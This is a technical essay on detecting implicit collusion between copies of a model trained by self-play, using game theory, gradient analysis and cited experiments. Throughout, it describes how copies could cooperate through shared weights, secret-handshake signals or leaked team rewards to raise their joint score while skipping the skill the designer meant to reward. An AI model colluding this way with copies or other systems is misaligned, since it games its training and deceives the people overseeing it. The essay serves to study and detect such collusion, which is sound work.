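# Detecting implicit collusion between copies of a model trained by self-play

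## Self-play, and what collusion between copies means

Self-play trains a game-playing system by having it play against current or past copies of itself. After each batch of games, a learning algorithm makes moves that led to good results more likely, and the adjusted system plays the next batch. Arthur Samuel used self-play for a checkers program in the 1950s, and TD-Gammon used it to learn master-level backgammon, as Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) recount in *Student of Games*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combined self-play with search, later reached the highest level of its day in chess, shogi and Go with very little human knowledge of those games.

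Developers now also apply self-play to language models. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 336 variants of two-player text games and trained a small open model on it. They give three reasons for using such games: the game engine computes the result, so the reward is easy to verify; play can supply any amount of data; and the opponent, being the same model, improves along with the learner. The model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, and then to 64.9 after its own self-play.

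All of this relies on the two copies competing. In some games, both would do better by going easy on each other, and training might reward them for that. Their scores would then rise without their skill improving.

### Why self-play should make a player strong

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation a player can observe. A payoff is the number a player receives from a game, and a policy's return is its average payoff. A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy with the highest return against that opponent. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always throws rock is to always throw paper. At the equilibrium, both players throw each shape with probability one third.

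In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, which is zero in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, some outcomes are better for both players than others.

In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Suppose the payoffs add up to c, and at the equilibrium the first player gets v and the second gets c − v. If a different policy replaces the second player's, it cannot earn more than c − v, because the original policy was already a best response. The first player therefore still gets at least v. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, conclude that self-play that reaches an equilibrium of such a game yields a policy that performs well against any later opponent. This is a guarantee of unilateral strength,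 meaning how well a policy does for itself against opponents that do not help it.

Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. If each new policy is a best response to the previous one and the sequence stops changing, the result is an equilibrium, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves. But the sequence can also cycle, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this cycling in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. In two-player zero-sum games the average of the policies over time does converge, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls it a methodological error to report only the final policy. These theoretical problems seem to matter somewhat less in practice. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé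 and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs on five large games and found that specialised methods with better theoretical support did not outperform generic ones.

They compared the algorithms by exploitability, which is how much a best response can gain against a policy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that also works in general-sum games. It measures how much more each player would earn by switching to a best response while the others kept their current policies, averaged over the players. This average is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

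The guarantee fails in a general-sum game because when a stranger earns less, the policy playing against it doesn't necessarily earn more. In MacQueen and Wright's example, two players each choose a or b, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. One training run may settle on a and another on b. Each resulting policy earns 1 when paired with its own copy but 0 when paired with the other policy.

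A constant sum also fails to rule out joint gains for two copies when there is a third player. In another game from MacQueen and Wright, whose payoffs add up to zero, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. If 1 and 2 attack each other while 0 relaxes, everyone gets nothing. Nobody can gain by changing alone, because if only player 1 or 2 switches to attacking player 0, that player wins β from 0 and loses β to the other. If both attack player 0 while 0 relaxes, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β.

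### Collusion, cheating and who pays

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) defines collusion as deliberate cooperation between two or more parties to the detriment of the rest. It distinguishes this from cheating, which means using actions or information that the rules forbid. Two poker players who show each other their cards are cheating, but a player who always raises after a partner raises, whatever the cards, breaks no rule. The double raise still drives the others out of the hand, and the pair takes the pot more often. Because each action is legal on its own, the paper's detection method measures how each player's actions affect everyone else's winnings.

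The distinction between cheating and collusion matters to anyone who builds a training environment. Li and colleagues let a language model write new games but fix the code that handles hidden information, so that one player cannot see what only the other should know. This blocks a form of cheating but would not prevent collusion. They guard against collusion separately, by making every game two-player and zero-sum.

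The word "deliberate" fits people better than policies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems such as trading algorithms, and treats AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition that leaves out intention, which *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) adopts. It compares what the colluders and their victims receive with what they would receive under some baseline way of playing. A stronger version also requires both ways of playing to be Nash equilibria. A definition based on outcomes suits self-play, but what counts as collusion then depends heavily on the baseline. For a training run, the natural baseline seems to be the play that the designer meant to reward.

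Collusion can be explicit, with communication between the parties, or tacit. In tacit collusion, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents arrive at a common strategy only by observing one another's actions. Implicit collusion between copies is play that raises their joint return, the sum of what both receive, at a third party's expense and without any agreement or message. Copies may not even need to observe each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause. Two copies' shared weights are such a cause, so both can choose the collusive move on the first turn, before there is anything to observe.

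Reading transcripts is a weak way to look for implicit collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) examined groups of language-model agents that had come to collude without being instructed to. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

The third party is whoever the collusion harms. In poker it is another player, and in a market where copies set the prices it is the customer. In two-player self-play nobody else is in the game, so the third party is the designer, whose reward the copies collect without learning the skill it was meant to teach.

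### A draw worth more than half a win

An invented game shows how this can happen. A win pays 1, a loss 0, and a draw 0.6 to each side. A policy can attack or play safe. Two safe players always draw, while a game with at least one attacker always has a winner. Two attackers win half their games each, and an attacker beats a safe player 65% of the time. The average payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

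| | Opponent attacks | Opponent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Play safe | 0.35 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individual incentives lead both players to a result that is worse for both than mutual cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) lists the conditions. The payoffs must rank, from highest to lowest, as betraying a cooperative partner, mutual cooperation, mutual betrayal, and being the one betrayed. Here they are 0.65, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35. Mutual cooperation must also give the pair a higher total payoff than one-sided betrayal, and here the totals are 1.2 and 1. Attacking is the best response to either choice, so both players attacking is the only equilibrium of a single game, although repeated play can have others.

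Suppose the designer wanted a model that attacks well. A policy that plays safe scores 0.6 per game in self-play and one that attacks scores 0.5, so the training score ranks them in the wrong order. The attacking policy scores higher against either type of outside opponent. It scores 0.5 against an attacker, compared with 0.35 for the safe policy, and 0.65 against a safe player, compared with 0.6.

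Exploitability understates how much a player in the safe pair can lose. A player who leaves the pair to attack gains only 0.05, but the partner loses 0.25. MacQueen and Wright call this second quantity vulnerability, meaning how far a policy's payoff can fall below what it earned with its training partner when it meets a new one. In a two-player constant-sum game, the two figures for this pair would be equal because one side's gain is the other's loss. Here the draw bonus makes them differ, and a standard exploitability calculation gives the smaller one.

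Setting the draw to 0.5 removes the joint gain, because the two players' scores then always sum to 1 and two copies of one policy average 0.5 each whatever they do. The incentive to learn to attack remains, since an attacker still scores 0.65 against a safe player, and switching from safe play to attack now gains 0.15 instead of 0.05. Li and colleagues use an equivalent scoring, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Any draw payoff between 0.5 and 0.65 keeps the dilemma. Above 0.65, safe play becomes the best response to safe play, so both players playing safe is an equilibrium even in a single game.

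The reward is badly chosen, but it differs from many bad rewards in that a player cannot exploit it alone. A safe player who meets an attacker does worse than if both had attacked. A player gets the extra 0.1 only if its partner also holds back, and in self-play the partner is a copy that is learning the same thing at the same time.

### What resembles collusion

Other things can make a policy behave differently with its copy than with a stranger, or make two copies look as if they are helping each other.

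A convention, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, is a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several workable solutions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studies conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Experienced players use a hint about one card to tell a partner something about another. The paper measures such habits by taking how often plays would be expected to fail if hints carried only their literal meaning, and subtracting how often they did fail. The difference was about 26 percentage points in human games, 22 for the trained agents that read most into a hint, and under 2 for agents trained to read hints literally. Conventions like these raise the joint return and may fail with a partner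 who has learned different ones, just as the safe policy does badly against an attacker. They are harmless because no one is made worse off by them. So a score that drops when the partner changes does not by itself establish collusion.

A blind spot is a weakness that both copies share. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, which learned Go by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by getting it to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones, even though the adversary loses to amateurs. Probably neither copy of KataGo had learned the attack, so they seldom if ever exploited the mistake in training games. The copies were not colluding, because one player's win in Go is the other's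 loss and they had no joint return to raise.

Finally, the designer may want the copies to cooperate. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has coding agents write a Hanabi policy that scores as highly as possible with independently written partners who follow the same published conventions. The instructions let the agents test a policy against a copy of itself, but warn that the policy with the best score in that test may not be the best one. Partners that help each other in this task are doing what the designer asked. The safe pair in the invented game also help each other, and a record of moves and payoffs would show mutual benefit in both cases. An investigator can't call one of them collusion without knowing what the designer intended the reward to achieve.

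## When joint outcomes can be equilibria

Two players in a constant-sum game have nothing to collude over, because whatever one gains the other loses. They also can't gain by moving together from one equilibrium to another, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff. Suppose two equilibria pay this player v and w. The player's strategy in the v equilibrium earns at least v against any opponent, including the one from the w equilibrium. But in the w equilibrium the player is already playing a best response to that opponent, so w is at least v. Swapping the two equilibria shows that v is at least w, so they are equal. If the game is also symmetric and the payoffs add up to c, each player gets c/2.

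Repeating a constant-sum game doesn't give the players a reason to collude either. Ten constant-sum games in a row form one larger constant-sum game if both players discount later games equally, as copies with the same training settings do. Promises and threats that span several games therefore can't increase the players' combined payoff.

Collusion between two copies requires an outcome that makes the pair better off. That outcome is an equilibrium only if neither copy can gain by deviating alone. Many reward schemes offer the joint gain but still let a copy gain by deviating.

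### How a joint gain arises

The simplest source of joint gains is a total reward that varies with the outcome, as with the draw that gives each side 0.6. Less obvious additions to a reward also make the total vary. Suppose a win gives 1, a loss gives 0, and each player loses 0.01 per turn because the designer wants to discourage stalling. Two copies that fight for 30 turns average 0.2 each. If the player who moves second always resigns on turn two, the copies average 0.48 each over many games, since each moves second half the time. This is not an equilibrium in a single game, because the player who resigns gets −0.02 and would do better to fight.

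A third player also creates room for a joint gain, as when two players in MacQueen and Wright's example both attack the third.

A judge's mistakes create a joint gain only under some scoring rules. If the judge must name one winner, a mistake changes who wins but not the players' total score. The copies may learn to mislead the judge, but each does so at the other's expense. The risk of collusion is greater when the judge grades each player separately and relies on the players to catch each other's errors.

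Suppose two copies each write an answer that contains a flaw. An answer scores 1 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The judge finds a flaw 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time when the other player points it out. Each copy therefore averages 0.7 if both stay silent and 0.1 if both criticise. Criticism earns the critic nothing, so mutual silence is an equilibrium even in a single game. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for each criticism that the judge confirms turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A player then averages 0.88 for criticising a silent partner, 0.7 if both stay silent, 0.28 if both criticise, and 0.1 for staying silent while being criticised. A bonus of two thirds makes the expected total constant, because criticising gains the critic 0.6 on average and loses the other player the same amount. If the judge found every flaw unaided, the copies would gain nothing by staying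 silent.

### Threats in repeated play

Repetition can make cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma stable, because a player who betrays its partner now may pay for it later.

C stands for cooperating, D for defecting, and r_DC for the payoff of a player who defects while the partner cooperates. In the draw-bonus game, C is playing safe and D is attacking, so r_DC = 0.65, r_CC = 0.6, r_DD = 0.5 and r_CD = 0.35. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. It can also be the probability that another round follows.

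The folk theorem states which payoffs repetition can support. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back at least to work by Friedman in 1971, and Fudenberg and Maskin extended it to discounted payoffs in 1986. In that paper's version, for any achievable payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as some equilibrium of the single game, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if γ is high enough. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy remains a best response after every possible history, so the players would want to carry out their threats.

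Their proof uses a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who cooperates with a grim-trigger partner gets r_CC in every round. A player who defects gets r_DC once and r_DD from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

r_CC / (1 − γ) ≥ r_DC + γ r_DD / (1 − γ),

which rearranges to

γ ≥ (r_DC − r_CC) / (r_DC − r_DD).

In the draw-bonus game this is 0.05 / 0.15, or 1/3.

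Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, punishes less. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different ones. After a single defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The defector gets r_DC and then r_DD in the two rounds where it would otherwise have had r_CC twice, and everything after that is the same. So cooperation holds when

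r_CC + γ r_CC ≥ r_DC + γ r_DD,

or

γ ≥ (r_DC − r_CC) / (r_CC − r_DD).

Here the threshold is 0.05 / 0.10, or 1/2. The other situations add no conditions. After mutual defection the partner is about to cooperate, so the comparison is the same. After a mismatch the partner is about to defect, so cooperating would both give a lower payoff and delay the return to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues state this threshold correctly in a proposition, but a later line of their paper has r_DC − r_DD as the numerator, which would give 1.5 here and wrongly rule out Pavlov at any discount factor.

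Neither strategy needs to remember more than the last round:

| Last round | Both cooperated | Both defected | Choices differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D |

The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the draw bonus. With the other payoffs unchanged, the lowest discount factor that supports safe play is:

| Payoff for a draw | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
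|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.87 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Pavlov fails for draws worth less than 0.575 because the defector loses less in one round of punishment than it gained by defecting. Grim trigger can support safe play for any draw value above 0.5 if the players are patient enough. When a draw is worth 0.6, they need little patience. A match lasts one and a half games on average with a continuation probability of 1/3, and two games with a probability of 1/2.

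Both thresholds are cases of a general condition due to the economist Abreu. At every point, including during a punishment, the most a player can gain by deviating once must not exceed what it loses from the punishment that follows. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses this condition to analyse collusion between learning agents. It calls an arrangement that meets the condition collusive only if a third party also ends up worse off than under the equilibrium of the game played once. A player that enforces collusion by threats must act differently after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates, and the paper proves a minimum size for that difference, which is useful for detection.

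The folk theorem does not predict that players will cooperate, because always defecting is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma also has equilibria in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time. Experiments with simple learners address the separate question of which of these equilibria, if any, a learning algorithm reaches.

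### Memory, observation and an uncertain end

Threats require some memory. A player that can't condition its choice on earlier rounds can't punish, so defecting against it costs nothing later.

The player must also be able to tell what its partner did. In the draw-bonus game, grim trigger needs only the results, since a draw means both played safe and any other result means someone attacked. Pavlov also needs to see the partner's moves, because a player who attacked can't tell from a win or a loss whether its partner attacked too. But Pavlov handles mistakes better. One mistaken attack permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players, while two Pavlov players return to cooperating after a single round of mutual attack. This probably matters in training, where learners deliberately try random actions.

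A betrayal is harder to detect when the agreed play is random or when a player can make slightly less effort than agreed, because one round gives little evidence of it. Capitaine and colleagues analyse players who run a statistical test on each other's past actions and switch to punishment once the evidence is strong enough. Slow detection raises the patience required, because γ raised to the power of the expected detection time must now exceed the threshold. If false alarms are negligible and detection takes ten rounds, the grim-trigger threshold of 1/3 becomes about 0.90. The result is also only an approximate equilibrium, since small deviations can go unpunished.

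The last requirement is that the match has no known final game. If both players know that a match has exactly 20 games, neither has a reason to cooperate in the twentieth. Their play in the nineteenth then can't affect the twentieth, so they defect in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier game. This reasoning fails if the number of games is infinite or if the match may continue after any game.

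A long training episode can meet all these conditions. When a language model plays several games in one conversation, or one negotiation with many offers, the transcript serves as its memory and shows each copy what the other did. If the reward is the plain sum over the episode, later rounds count as much as early ones, so γ is the probability that the episode continues. A copy can't retaliate for something that happened in a previous episode, because it starts each episode with an empty transcript.

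In theory, a fixed turn limit would undo cooperation, but the initial incentive to deviate can be tiny. In a 20-game match, two players who always play safe get 12 points each, while a player who attacks only in the last game gets 12.05. A noisy learning algorithm might take a long time to detect a difference of less than half a percent.

### Two against one in a zero-sum game

Researchers model joint gains against another player as an adversarial team game, in which teammates share one payoff and an opponent loses what they win. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) gives the basic solution. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the teammates choose their strategies independently and together secure the highest payoff they can against an opponent who plays a best response.

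Farina (2021) works through a small example in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*. Two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If all three match, the team wins 1 and the opponent loses 1. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. If the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, the opponent will choose whichever side both teammates are less likely to show, so the team's guaranteed expected payoff is the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). Its maximum is 1/4, when x and y are both 1/2.

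Now suppose the teammates share a coin toss hidden from the opponent, and both follow it. They always match each other and the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time. Coordination doubles the opponent's expected loss from 1/4 to 1/2, although nobody breaks a rule or sends a message during the game. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) gives the general figures for n players, including the opponent, with m actions each. A coordinated team gets 1/m and an uncoordinated one gets 1/m^(n−1), so three teammates with two actions each would get 1/2 instead of 1/8.

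The penny game also shows why checking for a Nash equilibrium is not enough. Suppose both teammates always show heads and the opponent always shows tails. The team gets nothing, but neither teammate can do better by switching alone, because they would no longer match each other. If they switched together, they would win every time until the opponent reacted. This equilibrium is worth 0 to the team, while the one in which everyone randomises evenly is worth 1/4, so equilibria no longer all have the same value. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that Nash equilibrium in general leaves out a team's joint deviations. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that team-maxmin equilibria do all share one value. But unlike in two-player zero-sum games, it then matters who commits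 to a strategy first. In the penny game, an uncoordinated team can guarantee itself only 1/4, while the opponent can't hold a team that knows its strategy below 1/2.

How much a team gains depends on when its members can communicate. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) studies teams that agree on tactics beforehand and then communicate only through their visible moves. Such teams can choose one of several joint plans at random just before play. They can also agree that certain moves will reveal something about a player's hidden cards, even though the opponent sees those moves too.

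Copies of a model fit this description closely. Training can replace the planning meeting, since both copies have whatever plan it produces. But shared weights don't provide a shared coin toss, so two copies that sample their moves independently are back at 1/4. Farina observes that teammates who can't talk could still seed a random number generator from a common signal such as a clock. For copies, the signal might be the date or an identifier in the prompt. But the opponent must not be able to work out the same plan. An opponent that is a third copy and reads the same signal can predict the team's pennies and avoid them every time.

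Copies also can't use their shared weights to tell each other what they observe during a game. Celli and Gatti give an example in which one teammate is a spy, who sees the opponent's move but has no choice to make. The team wins every time if the spy can communicate during the game, but only one time in m if the team can only plan beforehand. This example is close to the worst case. In random games, they found that teams lost extremely little by being unable to communicate.

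The theory assumes that teammates pool their winnings. Farina and colleagues note that members who can share the gains need no incentive to follow the plan. Two copies with separate rewards don't necessarily pool their winnings, so one may gain by leaving the plan. If copies fill every seat, another copy loses whatever two of them win.

### Recognising a copy in a single game

Retaliation needs a later round. A player that can recognise its partner as a copy may be able to cooperate without one.

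The clearest case is program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz developed in 2004 from earlier work. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the oldest cooperative example, a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and in the draw-bonus game the player who deviated then gets at most 0.5 instead of 0.6. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single game, and it doesn't require trust.

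The main objection is that players rarely have full access to each other's code. With neural networks, at least one of the models would also have to take as input a model at least as large as itself. In self-play the two programs are identical by construction, so a policy could cooperate without checking its partner's code. It would then also cooperate with a different program, unless it could identify its partner from something in the game.

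Oesterheld and colleagues replace the code with a single number that measures how different the two policies are. In their example, defecting gives a player 1 and cooperating gives the partner 3. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates when the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount x. It now defects with probability 2x, because its threshold is lower and the gap is larger, so it gains 2x on average. But the larger gap also makes the partner defect with probability x, so the first player loses 3x on average. Lowering the threshold therefore leaves that player worse off by x, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

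Learners struggle to find such equilibria unaided. Cooperating only with similar policies is a good strategy when the partner already does the same, but otherwise the best response is to defect. In a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation yielded −1 and mutual defection −5, two networks that repeatedly adapted to each other ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. Oesterheld and colleagues then added a pretraining stage in which networks learned to do well against both an exact copy and randomly generated policies. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at first but partly unlearned this behavior. The method also requires someone to provide a credible measure of similarity.

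*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity differently, defining an equilibrium in which a player considering a change of strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, as for exact copies, the players must choose a strategy that is best for both when both use it. In the draw-bonus game, a safe player who considers attacking expects a payoff of 0.5b + 0.65(1 − b), so mutual safe play is an equilibrium when b is at least 1/3. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger, with b replacing the chance of another round. Mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium once b exceeds 0.6.

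This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. One player's choice does not cause the other's, and attacking has a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

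Players may also recognise their own kind by a signal. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described a "secret handshake" that could let cooperation enter a population of defectors. A few newcomers give an otherwise meaningless signal, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. They do as well against defectors as defectors do, and better against each other, so they spread. Copies of a model could use an unusual opening move or turn of phrase as the signal.

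The main objection is that the handshake is easy to fake. In the draw-bonus game, a player who gives the handshake and then attacks gets 0.65 from a partner who plays safe, while an honest player gets 0.6. Such impostors can then spread and bring back mutual attack. If a draw were worth 0.7, an impostor would do worse than an honest player, and the handshake could move the population permanently from attacking to safe play.

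## What the training update optimises when both players share weights

Learning can stop at an equilibrium, and the update determines which one learning moves towards. The update is the rule that changes the model's weights after each batch of games. It usually follows a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the score. In self-play, the update could follow either of two gradients, because any change to the weights changes both players.

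Let J(a, b) be the average return of a player with weights a whose partner has weights b. If the game is symmetric, or if the copies swap seats at random, the partner's return is J(b, a). The two sets of weights are equal in self-play, but the gradient depends on whether one sets them equal before or after differentiating.

The unilateral gradient is ∂J/∂a, evaluated at a = b = θ. It measures what a player would gain by changing slightly while its partner stayed the same. The partner's part, ∂J/∂b, measures what the player would gain if only the partner changed. The joint gradient is their sum:

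∂J/∂a + ∂J/∂b = dJ(θ, θ)/dθ.

This is the slope of J(θ, θ), the average return per copy, which is half the joint return.

In a symmetric constant-sum game, J(a, b) + J(b, a) = c for any a and b. Setting both to θ gives J(θ, θ) = c/2 for every θ, so the joint gradient is zero. The unilateral gradient need not be zero, and a model that follows it can still learn to play well. In a general-sum game, the two parts of the joint gradient, one from each player's parameters, need not cancel. A model that follows the joint gradient then raises the joint return, whether or not it improves against other opponents.

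### The two gradients in the draw-bonus game

In the draw-bonus game, let p be a player's chance of playing safe and q its partner's. The payoff table gives

J(p, q) = 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.65(1 − p)q + 0.35p(1 − q) + 0.6pq.

Differentiating and then setting q = p gives a unilateral gradient of −0.15 + 0.10p and the partner's term of 0.15 + 0.10p, which sum to 0.20p.

| Chance of playing safe | Unilateral gradient | Partner's part | Joint gradient |
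|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

At every p above zero, the unilateral gradient pushes the model towards attack and the joint gradient pushes it towards safe play. Training on the unilateral gradient therefore ends with two attackers, while training on the joint gradient ends with two safe players. At p = 0 the joint gradient vanishes, because a draw requires both players to play safe and a pair that never does so gets no signal about the bonus.

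An update can also mix the two by adding a fraction λ of the partner's part to the unilateral gradient. With λ = 0.5, the model moves towards safe play if it already plays safe more than half the time, and towards attack otherwise. Near p = 1, a λ just over 0.2 is enough to move it towards safe play, because attacking raises the player's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the partner's by 0.25. A small λ may therefore keep a model playing safe if it already does so almost always, without changing the direction of the update for a model that usually attacks.

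If a draw is worth 0.5, the two parts are −0.15 and 0.15 for every p. A leak of size λ then only shrinks the update to −0.15(1 − λ). A developer who tested the training code on a constant-sum game would notice a complete leak, because the model would learn nothing. But they could easily mistake a partial leak for slow learning.

The unilateral gradient holds the partner's policy fixed, but the partner's moves can still change in response to the player's. In a repeated game the partner may punish an attack, and the gradient includes the effect of that punishment, so it can favour cooperation too. Bertrand and colleagues use one table of values for both players but update it using only player 1's reward. Their learners collude because they remember the last round, not because they share credit.

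### Where the partner's return gets in

Sharing weights does not by itself produce the joint gradient. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. It used REINFORCE, which raises or lowers the probability of each move in proportion to the return that followed. It weights each role's moves by that role's own return, so the expected update is the sum of the two roles' unilateral gradients. An update for one role still changes play in the other. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) analyses this coupling in models that attack and defend themselves.

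The most obvious way for the partner's return to enter the update is through a team reward, which gives each copy the sum of both returns. Differentiating J(a, b) + J(b, a) with respect to a alone, and then setting a = b, gives the joint gradient. Each copy then raises the joint return by maximising its own reward.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) compared individual and team rewards in a game about dividing ten coins. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1. They exchange messages and then claim coins, and if they claim too many, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Models trained on their own reward claimed everything and averaged 27.5 per round with each other. Models trained on the summed reward left the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9, almost the maximum of 50.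 But when a team-trained model played an individually trained one, the team-trained model got 17.5 and the other got 50.6. Cooperation in this game harms nobody outside the pair, so it is not collusion. In the draw-bonus game, training on the summed reward would teach the models to play safe.

Giving only one player a team reward has a different effect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, considered this for the prisoner's dilemma and found that it shifted the equilibrium so that the player rewarded with the sum of both players' rewards cooperates and the other defects.

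A less visible leak arises when the training program credits one player's return to both players' moves. A self-play transcript contains the moves of both copies. If the program treats it as a single sample and scales the update for every move by player 1's return, it reinforces whatever player 2 did to help player 1. The average update then equals the joint gradient. With a language model, mislabelling which player produced which parts of the transcript could be enough to cause this.

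Giving both copies the average of their two returns has the same effect. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, where they train a neural network to serve as a learning rule and sometimes have the rule play itself. They point out that in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the average is always zero, so self-play adds nothing to the gradient.

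Developers can also select for the joint return, even when the update is correct, if they choose checkpoints or hyperparameters by self-play score, which is J(θ, θ). Suppose nine training runs of the draw-bonus game end in attack and score 0.5, while a tenth drifts by chance into safe play and scores 0.6. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring run will keep the tenth. Over many rounds of tuning, this favours learning rates and starting points that make such drift more likely.

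In a constant-sum game, every policy gets the same score against itself when averaged over both players, so the self-play score can't be used to select better policies. Liu and colleagues' model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier at each of the three stages they report, although training improved its reasoning. A self-play score that rises steadily over training therefore suggests that the copies have found a joint gain, unless the game is cooperative by design.

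### Why a baseline is not a leak

Before reinforcing a move, most training methods calculate its advantage by subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, from the move's return. Computing the baseline from both copies' returns brings the partner's return into the calculation, but does not change the update on average.

At p = 0.5 in the draw-bonus game, playing safe earns 0.475 on average and attacking earns 0.575. The push towards attack is the difference, 0.10. Subtracting the same fixed baseline from both leaves that difference unchanged, whether the baseline is the player's own average, its partner's or the pair's. More generally, a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the move being evaluated.

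A baseline taken from the same game breaks this condition. Suppose the program subtracts the mean of the two players' returns in the game just played. A win then counts as 0.5, a loss as −0.5 and a draw as 0, so a draw is worth halfway between a win and a loss. The unilateral gradient becomes −0.15 at every p. This mistake happens to remove the reason to collude, but it would harm training in a game meant to teach cooperation.

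Piche and colleagues' results fit the theory. When they removed only the part of their method designed to encourage cooperation, every run ended in greedy play in all three of their games. They kept the store of past copies to play against and the baseline, which is the average return from other games that began with the same random seed.

Liu and colleagues reduce noise with a baseline called role-conditioned advantage estimation. It keeps a running average of returns for each role in each game, and subtracts the average for the role that made the move. If the player who moves first averages +0.4 because of its position, a baseline of zero reinforces most of its moves, good or bad, and discourages most of its opponent's. These errors cancel over enough games, but they can dominate a single batch.

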